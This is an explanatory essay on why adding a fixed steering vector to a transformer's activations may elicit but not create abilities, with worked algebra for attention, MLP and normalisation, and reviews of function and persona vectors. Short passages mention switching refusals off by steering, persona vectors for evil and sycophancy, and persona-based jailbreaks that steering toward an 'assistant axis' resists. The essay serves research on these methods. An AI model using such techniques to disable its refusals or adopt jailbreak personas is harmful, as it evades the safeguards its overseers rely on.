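# Why additive activation steering cannot supply computation that a model lacks

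## What is additive steering, and what is it said to be unable to do?

Additive activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to its internal state, and the model continues its calculation from the altered state. Researchers have used the method to change the topic and mood of a model's text, to switch its refusals on and off, and more recently to raise its scores on mathematics problems. This last result makes an older doubt about the method more relevant, namely that an added vector may only bring out what a model already has the means to do and may never give it an ability it lacks.

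### Inside the model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each token position has a vector that starts as an encoding of the token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it without overwriting it, so researchers call the running vector the residual stream. GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early steering work, has 48 layers and a vector of 1,600 entries at each position.

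A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the vector at one word can include information about an earlier word. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Very roughly, for the text "The capital of France is", attention might carry information about France to the last position, and an MLP sublayer might then add a component that favours "Paris". After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

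A model's weights determine what its attention and MLP sublayers do with a given input. GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. The activations, meaning the contents of the residual stream and the other intermediate values, differ between texts. Fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a model something new, changes the weights. Steering changes only the activations of a frozen model, one whose weights are left unchanged.

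### The steering rule

To steer, the experimenter picks a layer, a vector v and a strength α, and replaces the residual stream h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv.

Everything after that point runs as usual. A larger α steers more strongly, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that a vector can change the intended behaviour while damaging abilities it was not meant to affect, and that both effects can vary sharply with the layer and the strength.

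*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives a formal version of the rule in which the vector is added at every token position, including those of tokens the model has just generated. The steered state at one position therefore feeds into the calculation at the next. Some methods add the vector at only a few positions, and others use a separate vector for each layer. In all of them, the experimenter chooses the vector beforehand, and it does not depend on the question the model is about to answer. The argument that steering cannot supply missing computation depends on this.

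There are two main ways to obtain v. A contrastive vector comes from comparing activations:

v = (mean of h over examples that show a trait) − (mean of h over examples that do not).

The simplest steering vector comes from a single pair of examples. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get a steering vector. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Adding a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer made it write about weddings more than 90% of the time, up from about 2%. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* averages the differences over many pairs of examples, which tends to cancel what is peculiar to any one pair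 and keep the consistent difference between the two sides.

To train a vector v, the experimenter freezes the model's weights and adjusts only the entries of v, step by step, so that the steered model does better on some measure. This can be the probability of a target text or a reward for correct answers. *Activation Flow* (2026) describes how Sinii and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer on mathematical tasks, with a reward that a program could verify.

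A contrastive vector, in its usual form, is a difference between states that the same model has already been in. Training can produce any vector in the activation space, including one along a direction in which the model's states never vary in ordinary use. If a fixed vector can supply a new ability at all, a trained vector is therefore more likely to do so than a contrastive one.

### The doubt and the hope

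The claim that steering cannot teach a model new skills first appeared as a passing remark in a version of a paper that Turner and colleagues wrote for the 2025 ICLR conference. After calling fine-tuning more flexible than steering, they wrote, "we doubt activation engineering can e.g. teach a model a new skill." (Activation engineering is their general name for editing activations while a model runs.) They had built many steering vectors, so this was an informed guess, but they offered no experiment to support it and noted that they had not examined how their method affects reasoning.

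The same version also contains a more hopeful idea, which Turner and colleagues call an "elicitation overhang". Elicitation means bringing out an ability that the frozen weights already implement but that the model does not show by default. They argue that asking a model to think step by step greatly improves its scores on many tests without supplying information about the task or changing the model's algorithm, so the model must already have been able to score higher. They infer that models have more ability than anyone knows how to elicit, and they suspect that vectors can elicit some of it that prompts cannot.

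Their example is a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It might contain machinery for eloquence and machinery for mathematics. But none of its training text was both eloquent and mathematical, so an accurate imitator gives eloquent mathematical prose a very low probability, and possibly no prompt will produce any. A vector might engage both sets of machinery together. The model would then write something unlike anything it had written before, using only machinery it already had. I think this example shows why the doubt and the hope are compatible. The vector is supposed to bring out more of what the weights can already do, without adding to it.

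The doubt and the hope are therefore compatible, because a vector may widen the choice among behaviors the weights make possible, while the weights still limit what the model can do.

One objection is that steering changes the input to every layer after the point of injection, since each takes the residual stream as its input. Those layers then compute different things, and nobody knows everything that billions of weights would do with inputs that did not occur in training, so the result may go beyond what the model could already do. The success of steering was itself unexpected. Turner and colleagues point out that adding numbers to loosely chosen places in memory would make most programs produce garbage.

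An experiment by Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gives this reply some support. They fine-tuned language models with about 7 billion weights to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then altered the model's internal representation of that bit, left the written text unchanged, and looked at which state the model predicted next. In two versions of the task, the prediction followed the altered bit on 80% and 91% of test items, compared with about 2% for comparable edits in random directions. When they kept the altered state but swapped the upcoming move, the prediction changed to match, so the edit had changed what the model was computing from rather than simply planting an answer.

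The edit changed the model's computation but did not give the model a new ability. Fine-tuning had already put the rule for updating the state into the weights, and the edit changed the value the rule was applied to. The added vector also depended on the current state, whereas additive steering uses the same vector for every input.

Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, which are taken from a model's activations on worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. Vectors of natural size had very little effect, although they should have been enough if function vectors worked by recreating the state that the model naturally enters when it does the task. The vectors that did work were 77 times as long as the median natural change in one model and 26 times as long in the other. So even when steering produces a familiar skill, the vector may not have put the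 model into its usual state for that skill, and better answers alone cannot confirm that it worked merely by selecting an existing ability.

### Three senses of "lacking a computation"

Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "lack". People say a model lacks a computation when it does not perform that computation by default, when no prompt they have tried brings it out, or when the frozen weights do not produce it from any internal state. Whether a steering vector can help depends on which of these conditions holds.

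Steering can supply an ability that a model "lacks" only in the sense that it doesn't use it by default. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen1.5-7B, which solved 8.0% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, when it wasn't prompted to reason in steps. They extracted a direction for chain of thought (intermediate reasoning that a model writes out and then reads back) from a larger model in the same family, mapped it into the smaller model's activation space, and added it there, rescaling the state to its original length. The score rose to 20.1%. The instruction-tuned version of the smaller model reached 18.2% with an ordinary request to reason step by step, which suggests that the smaller model already had most of the ability but didn't use it by default.

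A model can have an ability that none of the prompts tried has elicited. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) followed small generative models through training on synthetic data. At certain points in training, interventions on a model's internal state showed that it could already manipulate a concept, although straightforward prompts could not yet get it to do so. Anyone testing with those prompts alone would have concluded that the ability was missing. A better prompt might have elicited it, and that possibility remains however many prompts have failed.

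Mishra and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the network, a steered state almost surely differs from every internal state that a prompt can produce. The possible prompts form a countable set, so the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Even if every prompt failed to produce a behaviour, it would therefore not follow that every steering vector must fail too. However, the theorem concerns exact equality. Two states that differ slightly can lead to the same text, so the theorem does not show that steering produces behaviour no prompt could match.

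A toy network shows what it means for frozen weights to be unable to produce a computation from any internal state. The network has two slots, each holding 0 or 1, and its frozen weights only add the two numbers and print the sum. Someone wants it to print 1 when the slots differ and 0 when they agree. It gets three of the four cases right, but for two 1s it prints 2. No fixed vector added to the slots can correct this, because it would shift all four outputs by the same amount. The output for two 1s would still exceed the output for two 0s by 2, and the task requires them to be equal. An experimenter could work out each answer and write it into the slots so that the network prints the right number, but then the experimenter would be doing the computing. A transformer does far more than add, so this result does not automatically carry over to it.

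The toy case also shows why one correct answer proves little. It may be easy to find a vector that pushes the model towards the right reply to a single question, but a computation has to give the right reply across many questions with different answers. In practice, *Activation Flow* finds that a shift fitted to one multiple-choice item generally does not transfer to new items, so its method fits a single shift to several items at once.

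The claim that steering cannot supply a missing computation is false if "missing" means absent from default behaviour, and doubtful if it means out of reach of the prompts someone has tried. It is a serious thesis about limits only if "missing" means that the frozen weights cannot produce the computation. Even then, it can become true by definition. Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability "latent" if steering or prompting can elicit it and "absent" if it requires explicit training. Under those definitions, no vector could supply an absent capability, because success would show that the capability had been latent. Testing the claim requires evidence about what the weights can compute that is independent of whether steering worked.

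### Why competence traits are the hard case

The distinction hardly matters for many uses of steering. Cheerfulness is a manner, so a model that writes cheerfully is fully cheerful even if everything it says is wrong. Good judgement, however, is a competence trait, which someone has only if they get things right, and wisdom may be another. If an experimenter builds a vector from well-judged and badly judged answers, the steered model might begin to write in measured sentences and mention risks. The vector may have brought into use a way of weighing those risks that the weights already implement. But if the weights implement no such method, the model may sound judicious while choosing the same bad option as before, and a reader who judges by tone could easily mistake it for a model that weighs the risks.

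## What does an added vector change inside a transformer?

### The same network at a shifted point

Suppose an experimenter adds αv to the residual stream at layer L. Everything the model does from there to the final probabilities is one fixed function of the residual stream; call it F. On an input whose residual stream at that layer is h, the ordinary model outputs F(h). The steered model outputs

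F(h + αv).

Here h stands for the vectors at all positions, and steering adds the same αv to each of them. The frozen weights completely determine F, so steering changes the input to F but not F itself. For a given text, the layers before L compute exactly what they would without steering, because information in a transformer passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Steering can affect those early layers only through the tokens that the model generates and then reads.

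This holds exactly for both contrastive and trained vectors, but it alone tells us little about what steering can achieve. Learning more requires tracing v through the parts of a layer.

Many of those parts are linear, which means that they multiply a vector by a fixed matrix W. For a linear part,

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv.

Steering adds the same constant, αWv, to the output for every input. The outputs for two inputs h₁ and h₂ therefore still differ by W(h₁ − h₂), as they did before steering. If F were linear from end to end, steering would do no more than the vector in the previous section's toy adder, which shifted all four sums together and could not correct just one.

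*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes steering as adding a learned bias to the activations. Because the bias is constant, one would expect it to suit behaviours that need roughly the same change on every input. Consistent with this, across 36 sets of two-choice questions, contrastive vectors worked more reliably when the activation differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions.

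Any change in how a model treats inputs relative to one another must therefore come from its nonlinear parts. Inside a layer these are the attention weights, the activation function of the MLP sublayer, and normalisation, a rescaling step before each sublayer. They soon turn the added constant into a shift that depends on the input. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 28 layers, one layer at a time, and measured how the vector shifted the residual stream at each later layer. They compared the shift at each token with the average shift, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. One layer after the injection the similarity was at least 0.8, so nearly every token had moved in much the same direction. For vectors injected early,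 the similarity fell to about 0.3 deeper in the network, then rose again in the last layers.

### Attention

An attention head lets each position collect information from the positions up to and including its own. The collecting position supplies a query, and each position it can collect from supplies a key. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors that the head reads at positions i and j, the score of key j for query i is

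xᵢᵀHxⱼ,

where H is a fixed matrix, the product of the head's query and key weights divided by a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights: it exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for each query add up to 1.

Now add v at every position, with the strength folded into v. The score becomes

(xᵢ + v)ᵀH(xⱼ + v) = xᵢᵀHxⱼ + xᵢᵀHv + vᵀHxⱼ + vᵀHv.

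The second and fourth terms do not contain j. For a given query they add the same number to every score, which multiplies every exponential by the same factor, and the division removes that factor again. Two terms remain. If aᵢⱼ was the old attention weight, the new one is proportional to

aᵢⱼ · exp(vᵀHxⱼ).

The multiplier depends on the key and is the same for every query. Steering can therefore make every position attend more to, say, numbers or negations, but it cannot add a different shift in attention for each query. Only the term xᵢᵀHxⱼ matches the content of a query against the content of a key, and it does not contain v.

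This algebra predates its use in steering. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) splits the score in the same way to show that adding a constant to all keys has no effect. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) tested this on trained models in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*. They took a classifier that judged the sentiment of sentences with 96.4% accuracy and replaced its built-in attention constants with random numbers between −5 and 5. Randomising the key constants left accuracy unchanged, while randomising the query constants cut it to 70.1%. Randomising the value constants, which belong to the information that a head passes on, cut it to 49.1%, about what guessing would give. Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, prove the corresponding result for steering vectors and conclude that there is no point in steering keys.

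A shared preference among keys can still matter a great deal. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, studied image classifiers and found that in deep layers a few tokens receive most of the attention almost regardless of the query. They added to each head a learned score for every token, calculated from that token alone. The score multiplies the token's weight by the same factor for all queries. The term vᵀHxⱼ has the same form. After fine-tuning, they used the scores to discard tokens from attention, keeping 90% in the first layer and only 10% in the last, and retained most of the accuracy. If language models are at all similar, a vector that changes the shared preference controls a large part of what attention does.

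For language models, there is evidence from a variant of steering that adds the vector to the queries inside each head. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that in texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens accounted for 80% of the attention. Steering often moved attention from these tokens to less informative ones, and did so more at higher strengths. When Luo and colleagues removed from the vector the directions in which keys differ most, the models kept their abilities but the steering largely stopped working. That fits the derivation, because a query vector can act only by favouring some keys over others.

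### Two lookups that no vector can swap

A shared preference cannot make two queries swap the keys they favor. For example, a head might have two queries and two keys, A and B. Query 1 has scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, and query 2 has scores of 1 for A and 2 for B. In a sentence about Anna and Ben, such a head might connect "she" to Anna and "he" to Ben. Swapping both connections would require query 1 to favor B and query 2 to favor A.

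The vector changes the scores of A and B by amounts that are the same for both queries. Let c be the change in A's score minus the change in B's. For query 1, A's score minus B's was 1 and is now 1 + c. For query 2, this difference was −1 and is now −1 + c. Swapping the first lookup requires c to be below −1, while swapping the second requires it to be above 1. No value of c meets both conditions, so no vector of any length or direction can swap both lookups.

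| Value of c | Weight of query 1 on A | Weight of query 2 on A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |
| −3 | 12% | 2% |

Strong steering sends both queries to A or both to B. The swap itself is simple to compute. Reversing the sign of H would perform it by changing the scores to −2 and −1 for query 1, and −1 and −2 for query 2. This changes how queries match keys, which a preference shared by both queries cannot do, although a change of weights can. A later section examines a theorem based on similar algebra about prefix-tuning, a related method that trains vectors placed ahead of the prompt.

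The proof depends on four simplifications, and real models violate most of them. The first is that the experimenter adds v at every position. If only A receives v, the term xᵢᵀHv enters A's score but not B's, so it no longer cancels. This term depends on the query, so it could be −2 for query 1 and 2 for query 2, and the swap would then succeed. However, the experimenter would need to know A's position, which changes from text to text. A common compromise is to steer only the tokens the model generates. The same term then shifts attention between the prompt and the answer so far, by an amount that depends on the query.

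Position also matters because most current language models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, which in effect makes H vary with the distance between i and j. Torop and colleagues leave these rotary positions out for brevity and note that minor modifications cover them. A vector added to the residual stream enters before the rotation, so xᵢᵀHv no longer cancels, and a query can give more weight to tokens at a certain distance. With suitable spacing, this might swap the two lookups in a particular sentence. But the term contains no xⱼ, so it cannot depend on which token is at that distance.

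Normalisation also disturbs the cancellation, because it divides each position's vector by its length, and steering changes those lengths by different amounts. If the lengths stay similar, the result still holds approximately.

The last simplification is probably the most important. The derivation covers the first attention layer after the injection, where every position has moved by the same v. Sinii and colleagues found that in later layers, different tokens have moved in different directions. Keys then no longer share a common shift, and a later head may match queries to keys in ways that it did not before. The strict limit in the two-query example therefore applies only to one head in one layer, not to the whole model. Luo and colleagues chose to study query steering because a vector added to the residual stream alters queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once, so its effect on attention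 does not reduce to a single term.

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, one from each position, calculated as Wxⱼ for some fixed W. Leaving normalisation aside, steering adds Wv to every value. The weights sum to 1, so this part of the vector's effect is again to add a constant, Wv, whatever the attention pattern.

In some cases that constant matters more than any change in the attention pattern. Sinii and colleagues took a vector trained for the penultimate layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fed it into one component of the last layer at a time. Feeding it into any single query or key calculation did little. When the vector bypassed attention, it kept more than half of its benefit, and adding it to the values of one head recovered the rest. A new vector trained for the point just after attention worked as well as the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model,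 they could not trace the remaining benefit to any single head, but a vector trained for the point after attention again matched the original. In a case study of refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) likewise finds that freezing the attention weights mattered little, while blocking the vector's effect on values or on the MLP sublayers weakened the steering considerably. For vectors like these, changes in how the model treats its inputs are more likely to be found in the MLP than in the attention pattern.

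### The MLP sublayer

A standard MLP sublayer calculates

Wₒᵤₜ φ(Wᵢₙx + b),

where each row of Wᵢₙ belongs to one neuron, b contains a constant for each neuron, and φ is a nonlinear function that is close to zero for negative numbers. A neuron is active when its weighted sum of the input exceeds a threshold, and Wₒᵤₜ determines what it then adds to the residual stream. Steering turns the expression into

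Wₒᵤₜ φ(Wᵢₙx + b + αWᵢₙv).

The vector acts as a change in the bias b. Each neuron still responds to the same weighted sum and still writes in the same direction when active, but its threshold has moved. Some neurons therefore become active on inputs that previously left them inactive, and others stop being active on inputs that previously activated them.

Moving a neuron's threshold can change the logical function it computes. Suppose a neuron adds two features, each 0 or 1, and fires when the sum exceeds 1.5, so it fires only if both are present. If a steering vector lowers the threshold to 0.5, the neuron fires when at least one is present. The same weights now compute "or" instead of "and".

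No threshold makes this neuron fire only when exactly one feature is present, because the sum is larger when both are. Two neurons can do this together. Suppose both fire when the sum exceeds 1.5, and the layer subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's. The outputs always cancel, so the layer outputs 0. Suppose the first neuron also reads an entry of the residual stream that is normally 0. Adding a vector along that entry can lower the first neuron's threshold to 0.5 without changing the second's. The layer then outputs 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise, which the toy adder could not do.

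This example is awkward for the view that steering merely amplifies what a model already does. Before steering, the layer computed nothing of interest, and adding one constant made it compute something that a linear network cannot. But the frozen weights supplied all the parts, including two neurons that read the right features and an output that subtracts one from the other. In the terms of the previous section, the layer lacked the computation by default but not from every internal state. The algebra of a single MLP sublayer therefore does not rule out surprising results. How often trained networks contain such parts, and whether one vector could combine many of them at once, are separate questions.

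GPT-2-XL has 6,400 neurons in each MLP sublayer, but a vector added to its residual stream has only 1,600 entries, so the experimenter cannot set each neuron's threshold independently. A vector that moves one threshold will generally move many others too, and the frozen matrix Wᵢₙ determines by how much.

Most recent models use a gated MLP, which calculates D(φ(Gx) ⊙ Ux), where D, G and U are weight matrices, φ is the activation function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first factor, φ(Gx), gates the second. Adding a vector v to x shifts the thresholds of the gates and also adds the constant Uv to Ux. Since the input determines which gates are open, different parts of Uv reach the output on different inputs. Steering can therefore do somewhat more in a gated MLP than shift thresholds.

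*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares how a gated MLP responds to a small shift Δx in its input and to a small change in its weights. To a first approximation, the two effects have similar forms. Steering contributes GΔx where fine-tuning contributes (ΔG)x, and UΔx where fine-tuning contributes (ΔU)x. Fine-tuning also adds the term (ΔD)m, where m is the activity of the neurons, and no shift applied before the MLP reproduces this term.

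Adila and colleagues, however, let their shift depend on the input, and the similarity between steering and a weight change requires this. The term (ΔG)x varies with the input x, and a shift that is a function of x can vary with it. In additive steering, the corresponding term is Gv, which is the same for every input. A fixed vector can therefore match the effect of a weight change only to the extent that the weight change adds the same thing on every input.

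### Normalisation

The derivations so far place no limit on the strength. It might seem that a long enough vector could move any threshold as far as the experimenter likes. Normalisation prevents this. In its simplest form it divides a vector by its length and multiplies by a constant, so that the sublayer always receives an input of the same size. Up to that constant,

norm(h + αv) = (h + αv) / ‖h + αv‖ = (h/α + v) / ‖h/α + v‖.

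As α grows, h/α shrinks towards zero and the result approaches v/‖v‖, the direction of v. The common variant that first subtracts the average entry behaves the same way, with v replaced by v minus its average. In the limit, the sublayer receives the same vector at every position and for every text, so its output no longer depends on the text.

If h and v have equal length and are perpendicular, the input's own content makes up 71% of the length of the normalised vector at a strength of 1, 32% at 3, and about 10% at 10. The differences between inputs, which the sublayer needs to tell them apart, shrink in the same proportion. The residual stream still contains h, and a later layer that happened to subtract v would recover it. But every sublayer applies its own normalisation to the stream before using it, and so does the final step that calculates the probabilities.

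Attention loses its matching of queries to keys even sooner. Normalization divides both sides of the score by the new length, so in the tidy case xᵢᵀHxⱼ shrinks by a factor of 1 + α². It falls to a tenth of its former size at a strength of 3, and to about 1% at 10. The shared preference, vᵀHxⱼ, is multiplied by α/(1 + α²), which peaks at a strength of 1, so strengthening the vector beyond that point weakens the preference too. As the strength grows, the scores become nearly equal, and each position takes something close to a plain average of everything before it. Real activations are less tidy, and these percentages may not hold for any particular model, but the part of attention that depends on both query and key should still fail first.

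This agrees with common experience. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that too little strength fails to change behaviour and too much degrades performance. Mishra and colleagues could use a strength of 2 for a persona vector in one small model but had to use 1 in two others, which produced garbage at 2. Normalisation is probably not the only cause of such failures, because Luo and colleagues added vectors to the queries, after the normalisation step, and still saw attention drift away from important tokens. A later section covers measured losses of ability.

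Normalisation can also weaken the vector instead of the input. Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The score was 35.5% with the vector at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25, but only about 21% at layers 23 and 24. Most of the gap disappeared when they trained a vector for the point just after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, so that step had been limiting the vector's effect. The residual stream may already be so long at that depth that dividing by its length leaves little of v.

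### Steered states that no prompt reaches

Steering evaluates F at a shifted point. Mishra and colleagues' theorem, introduced in the previous section, shows that the model almost surely could not have reached that point by reading any text, so a steering vector is not just a shortcut to a state that some prompt would produce. They build on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states, so that one can in principle recover a prompt from its state.

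The theorem has three versions. The first covers random vectors, and the second covers contrastive vectors computed from at least two examples on each side. The third covers a vector built to make the steered state at one position equal the state that some other prompt produces. Even then, the states at the next position almost surely differ. The proofs require smooth activation functions and do not cover quantisation, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory. However, Mishra and colleagues ran the same tests on one model rounded to 4 bits and got similar results.

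The theorem concerns only exact matches, so it would hold even for a vector a billionth of the usual length, which would change nothing in the model's output. How far steered states lie from natural ones matters more, and the experiments are more informative about that.

Mishra and colleagues tested three models with between half a billion and about a billion weights, using ten prompts for a refusal vector and ten for a persona vector. Their search goes through a prompt one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one whose internal state matches the target. The search recovered the original prompts from ordinary states in all three models, but with steered states it failed at the first token every time, and even the closest token was far off. When they took the closest token anyway and continued, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering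 strengths. The model's answer to the recovered prompt was the ordinary, unsteered one.

Steering therefore moves the model's state away from the unsteered state for the same request, to a point that the search did not reach with any text, so the result does not resemble the state for a differently worded request. The search covered only prompts of the original length, so a longer one might come closer. To check, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to behave as the steered model did, but its internal states moved further from the steered ones. In another test, they had the same model copy out a steered answer word for word, and its states still did not match the steered ones.

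These results partly support the earlier objection that steering might take a model beyond what it could already do, because the later layers run on inputs unlike those that ordinary text produces. But training did not optimize those layers to do anything useful with such inputs. Mishra and colleagues caution that a model's behavior under steering may reflect unnatural internal states rather than computations it can carry out when prompted. They leave open how close a prompt could come to a steered state without matching it.

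## How can one vector switch a model into another mode or persona?

A steered model can write fluent text in a recognisable manner, even though no prompt has been found to produce similar internal states. It may translate into French, flatter the user or claim a human name and birthplace. Each behaviour requires many word choices, and the experimenter adds the same vector throughout. The most likely explanation is that many of the model's calculations already depend on a shared feature, which the vector changes.

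### A gate between two finished results

Suppose a network has worked out two results, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One entry of its residual stream, m, records the mode, meaning which of several learned ways of continuing the text is in use. The next sublayer calculates

ReLU(a + m − 1) + ReLU(b − m),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. When m is 0, the first term is 0, because a − 1 cannot be positive, and the second term is b. When m is 1, the first term is a and the second is 0. Adding 1 to m therefore replaces b with a on every input, although the added vector contains no information about either.

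| Value of m | Output for a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | Output for a = 0.3, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The result a may come from a long calculation. For example, a could represent the French word for what the model is about to write, and b the English word. If the network's French is poor, a will be a poor French word, and the gate will pass it on without improving it. The same entry m can feed thousands of such gates, so a small change to m can have a large effect.

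A network can select a procedure before running either one. If gates of this kind come at the start of each procedure, the unused one receives only zeros and does nothing until m changes. Steering then starts a calculation the model would not otherwise have run on that text, but the frozen weights still determine every step.

The gate works properly only near m = 0 and m = 1. Halfway between, the output in the table matches neither result. At m = 2, the output is too large by 1, and later layers receive numbers outside the range they were trained on.

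Several gates can also work independently. Ten on/off gates allow 1,024 combinations of settings, and the training text may have included only a few of them. The eloquent mathematician that Turner and colleagues imagined would be a combination absent from the training text, but the model would already have the computation needed for each setting.

### Function vectors

Early evidence for such switches in language models came from simple tasks. A model given "up: down, wet: dry, early:" will probably continue with "late", so something inside it must represent that the examples are opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to a few attention heads, including ten in the 6-billion-weight model GPT-J. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task and summed the averages to get a function vector. Then they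 added this vector at the last token of a prompt with no examples. Average accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation, rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the largest Llama 2 model.

These percentages cover only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten worked examples. They measure how much of an existing ability the vector brought out, so this experiment could not have shown a vector creating a new ability.

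Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a procedure that the model then carries out. The vectors worked in early and middle layers but lost most of their effect in late ones, as expected if later layers have to run the procedure. A vector that only made certain words more likely should still have worked in late layers. The researchers also replaced the opposites vector with one that favoured the same 100 output words, and accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

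Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, replaced the state at one position with one computed from examples, instead of adding to it. Across 18 simple tasks, models given this state kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they reached with the examples in the prompt, while models given neither the state nor the examples reached only 10–20%. The new state could also override conflicting examples. When the prompt showed past tenses but the state came from examples of "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

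Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make new ones. Todd and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with the task of reading a list of countries and naming the capital of the last. They took the vector for naming the first country's capital, added the vector for copying the last item and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the resulting vector, GPT-J reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when given ten worked examples of the full task. Apparently, one setting controlled which item the model used and another controlled what it did with that item, so the vector made better use of the existing weights than the examples did. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last item into French, reaching 6% accuracy against 45% for the examples.

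A steering vector can give weak results even when the model has the ability. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, Postmus and Abreu (2024) steered GPT-J to name capitals by adding an average activation, and it was right 32% of the time. Without changing the weights, they raised this to 64% by correcting the vector with mean-centring, and to 82% by multiplying the state by a matrix instead of adding a vector.

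The mechanism is still partly unknown. One sign of this is that Shih and colleagues needed unnaturally long function vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) also reports that function vectors had not yet worked on Google's Gemma 3 models when the prompt contained no examples.

### Personas and the default assistant

The way developers train models suggests that personas may work like tasks. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that a network trained to predict text by many different people learns to simulate many different characters. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, then elicits and refines one of these characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

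Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding directions that correspond to character traits. As *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains, the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The experimenter prompts a model to show the trait and to show its opposite, and a second model scores the responses and discards those that don't show what the prompt asked for. The persona vector is the contrastive vector computed from the remaining responses. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on traits such as evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and a tendency to make things up.

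Moskvoretskii and colleagues then asked when these directions form. They extracted vectors for four traits from 17 snapshots of the open model OLMo-3-7B, taken during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early snapshots still steered the finished assistant, though later ones had more effect. The early network could barely write coherent text, so the fluency of the steered answers must have come from the finished model's weights rather than from the early vectors.

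The four traits also developed at different speeds. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour lagged because it requires an understanding of context that the model was still acquiring. If they are right, a direction for a demanding trait becomes useful only once the weights can support it.

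In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the assistant, and the default assistant lay near the assistant-like end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean over the roles.

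Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to adopt other personas. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen 3 32B named its developer without steering, but answered that it was born in São Paulo when steered. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant reduced the success of jailbreaks that assigned the model a persona to get harmful answers. Without steering, these jailbreaks had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time.

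The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues took it from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the versions that had only been pretrained. When completing sentences such as "My job is to", the steered models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as people with a religious purpose. Ordinary conversation also moves a model along the axis. Across the three models, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell. Steering therefore directly sets a position that text normally sets, even if no text would produce the whole steered state.

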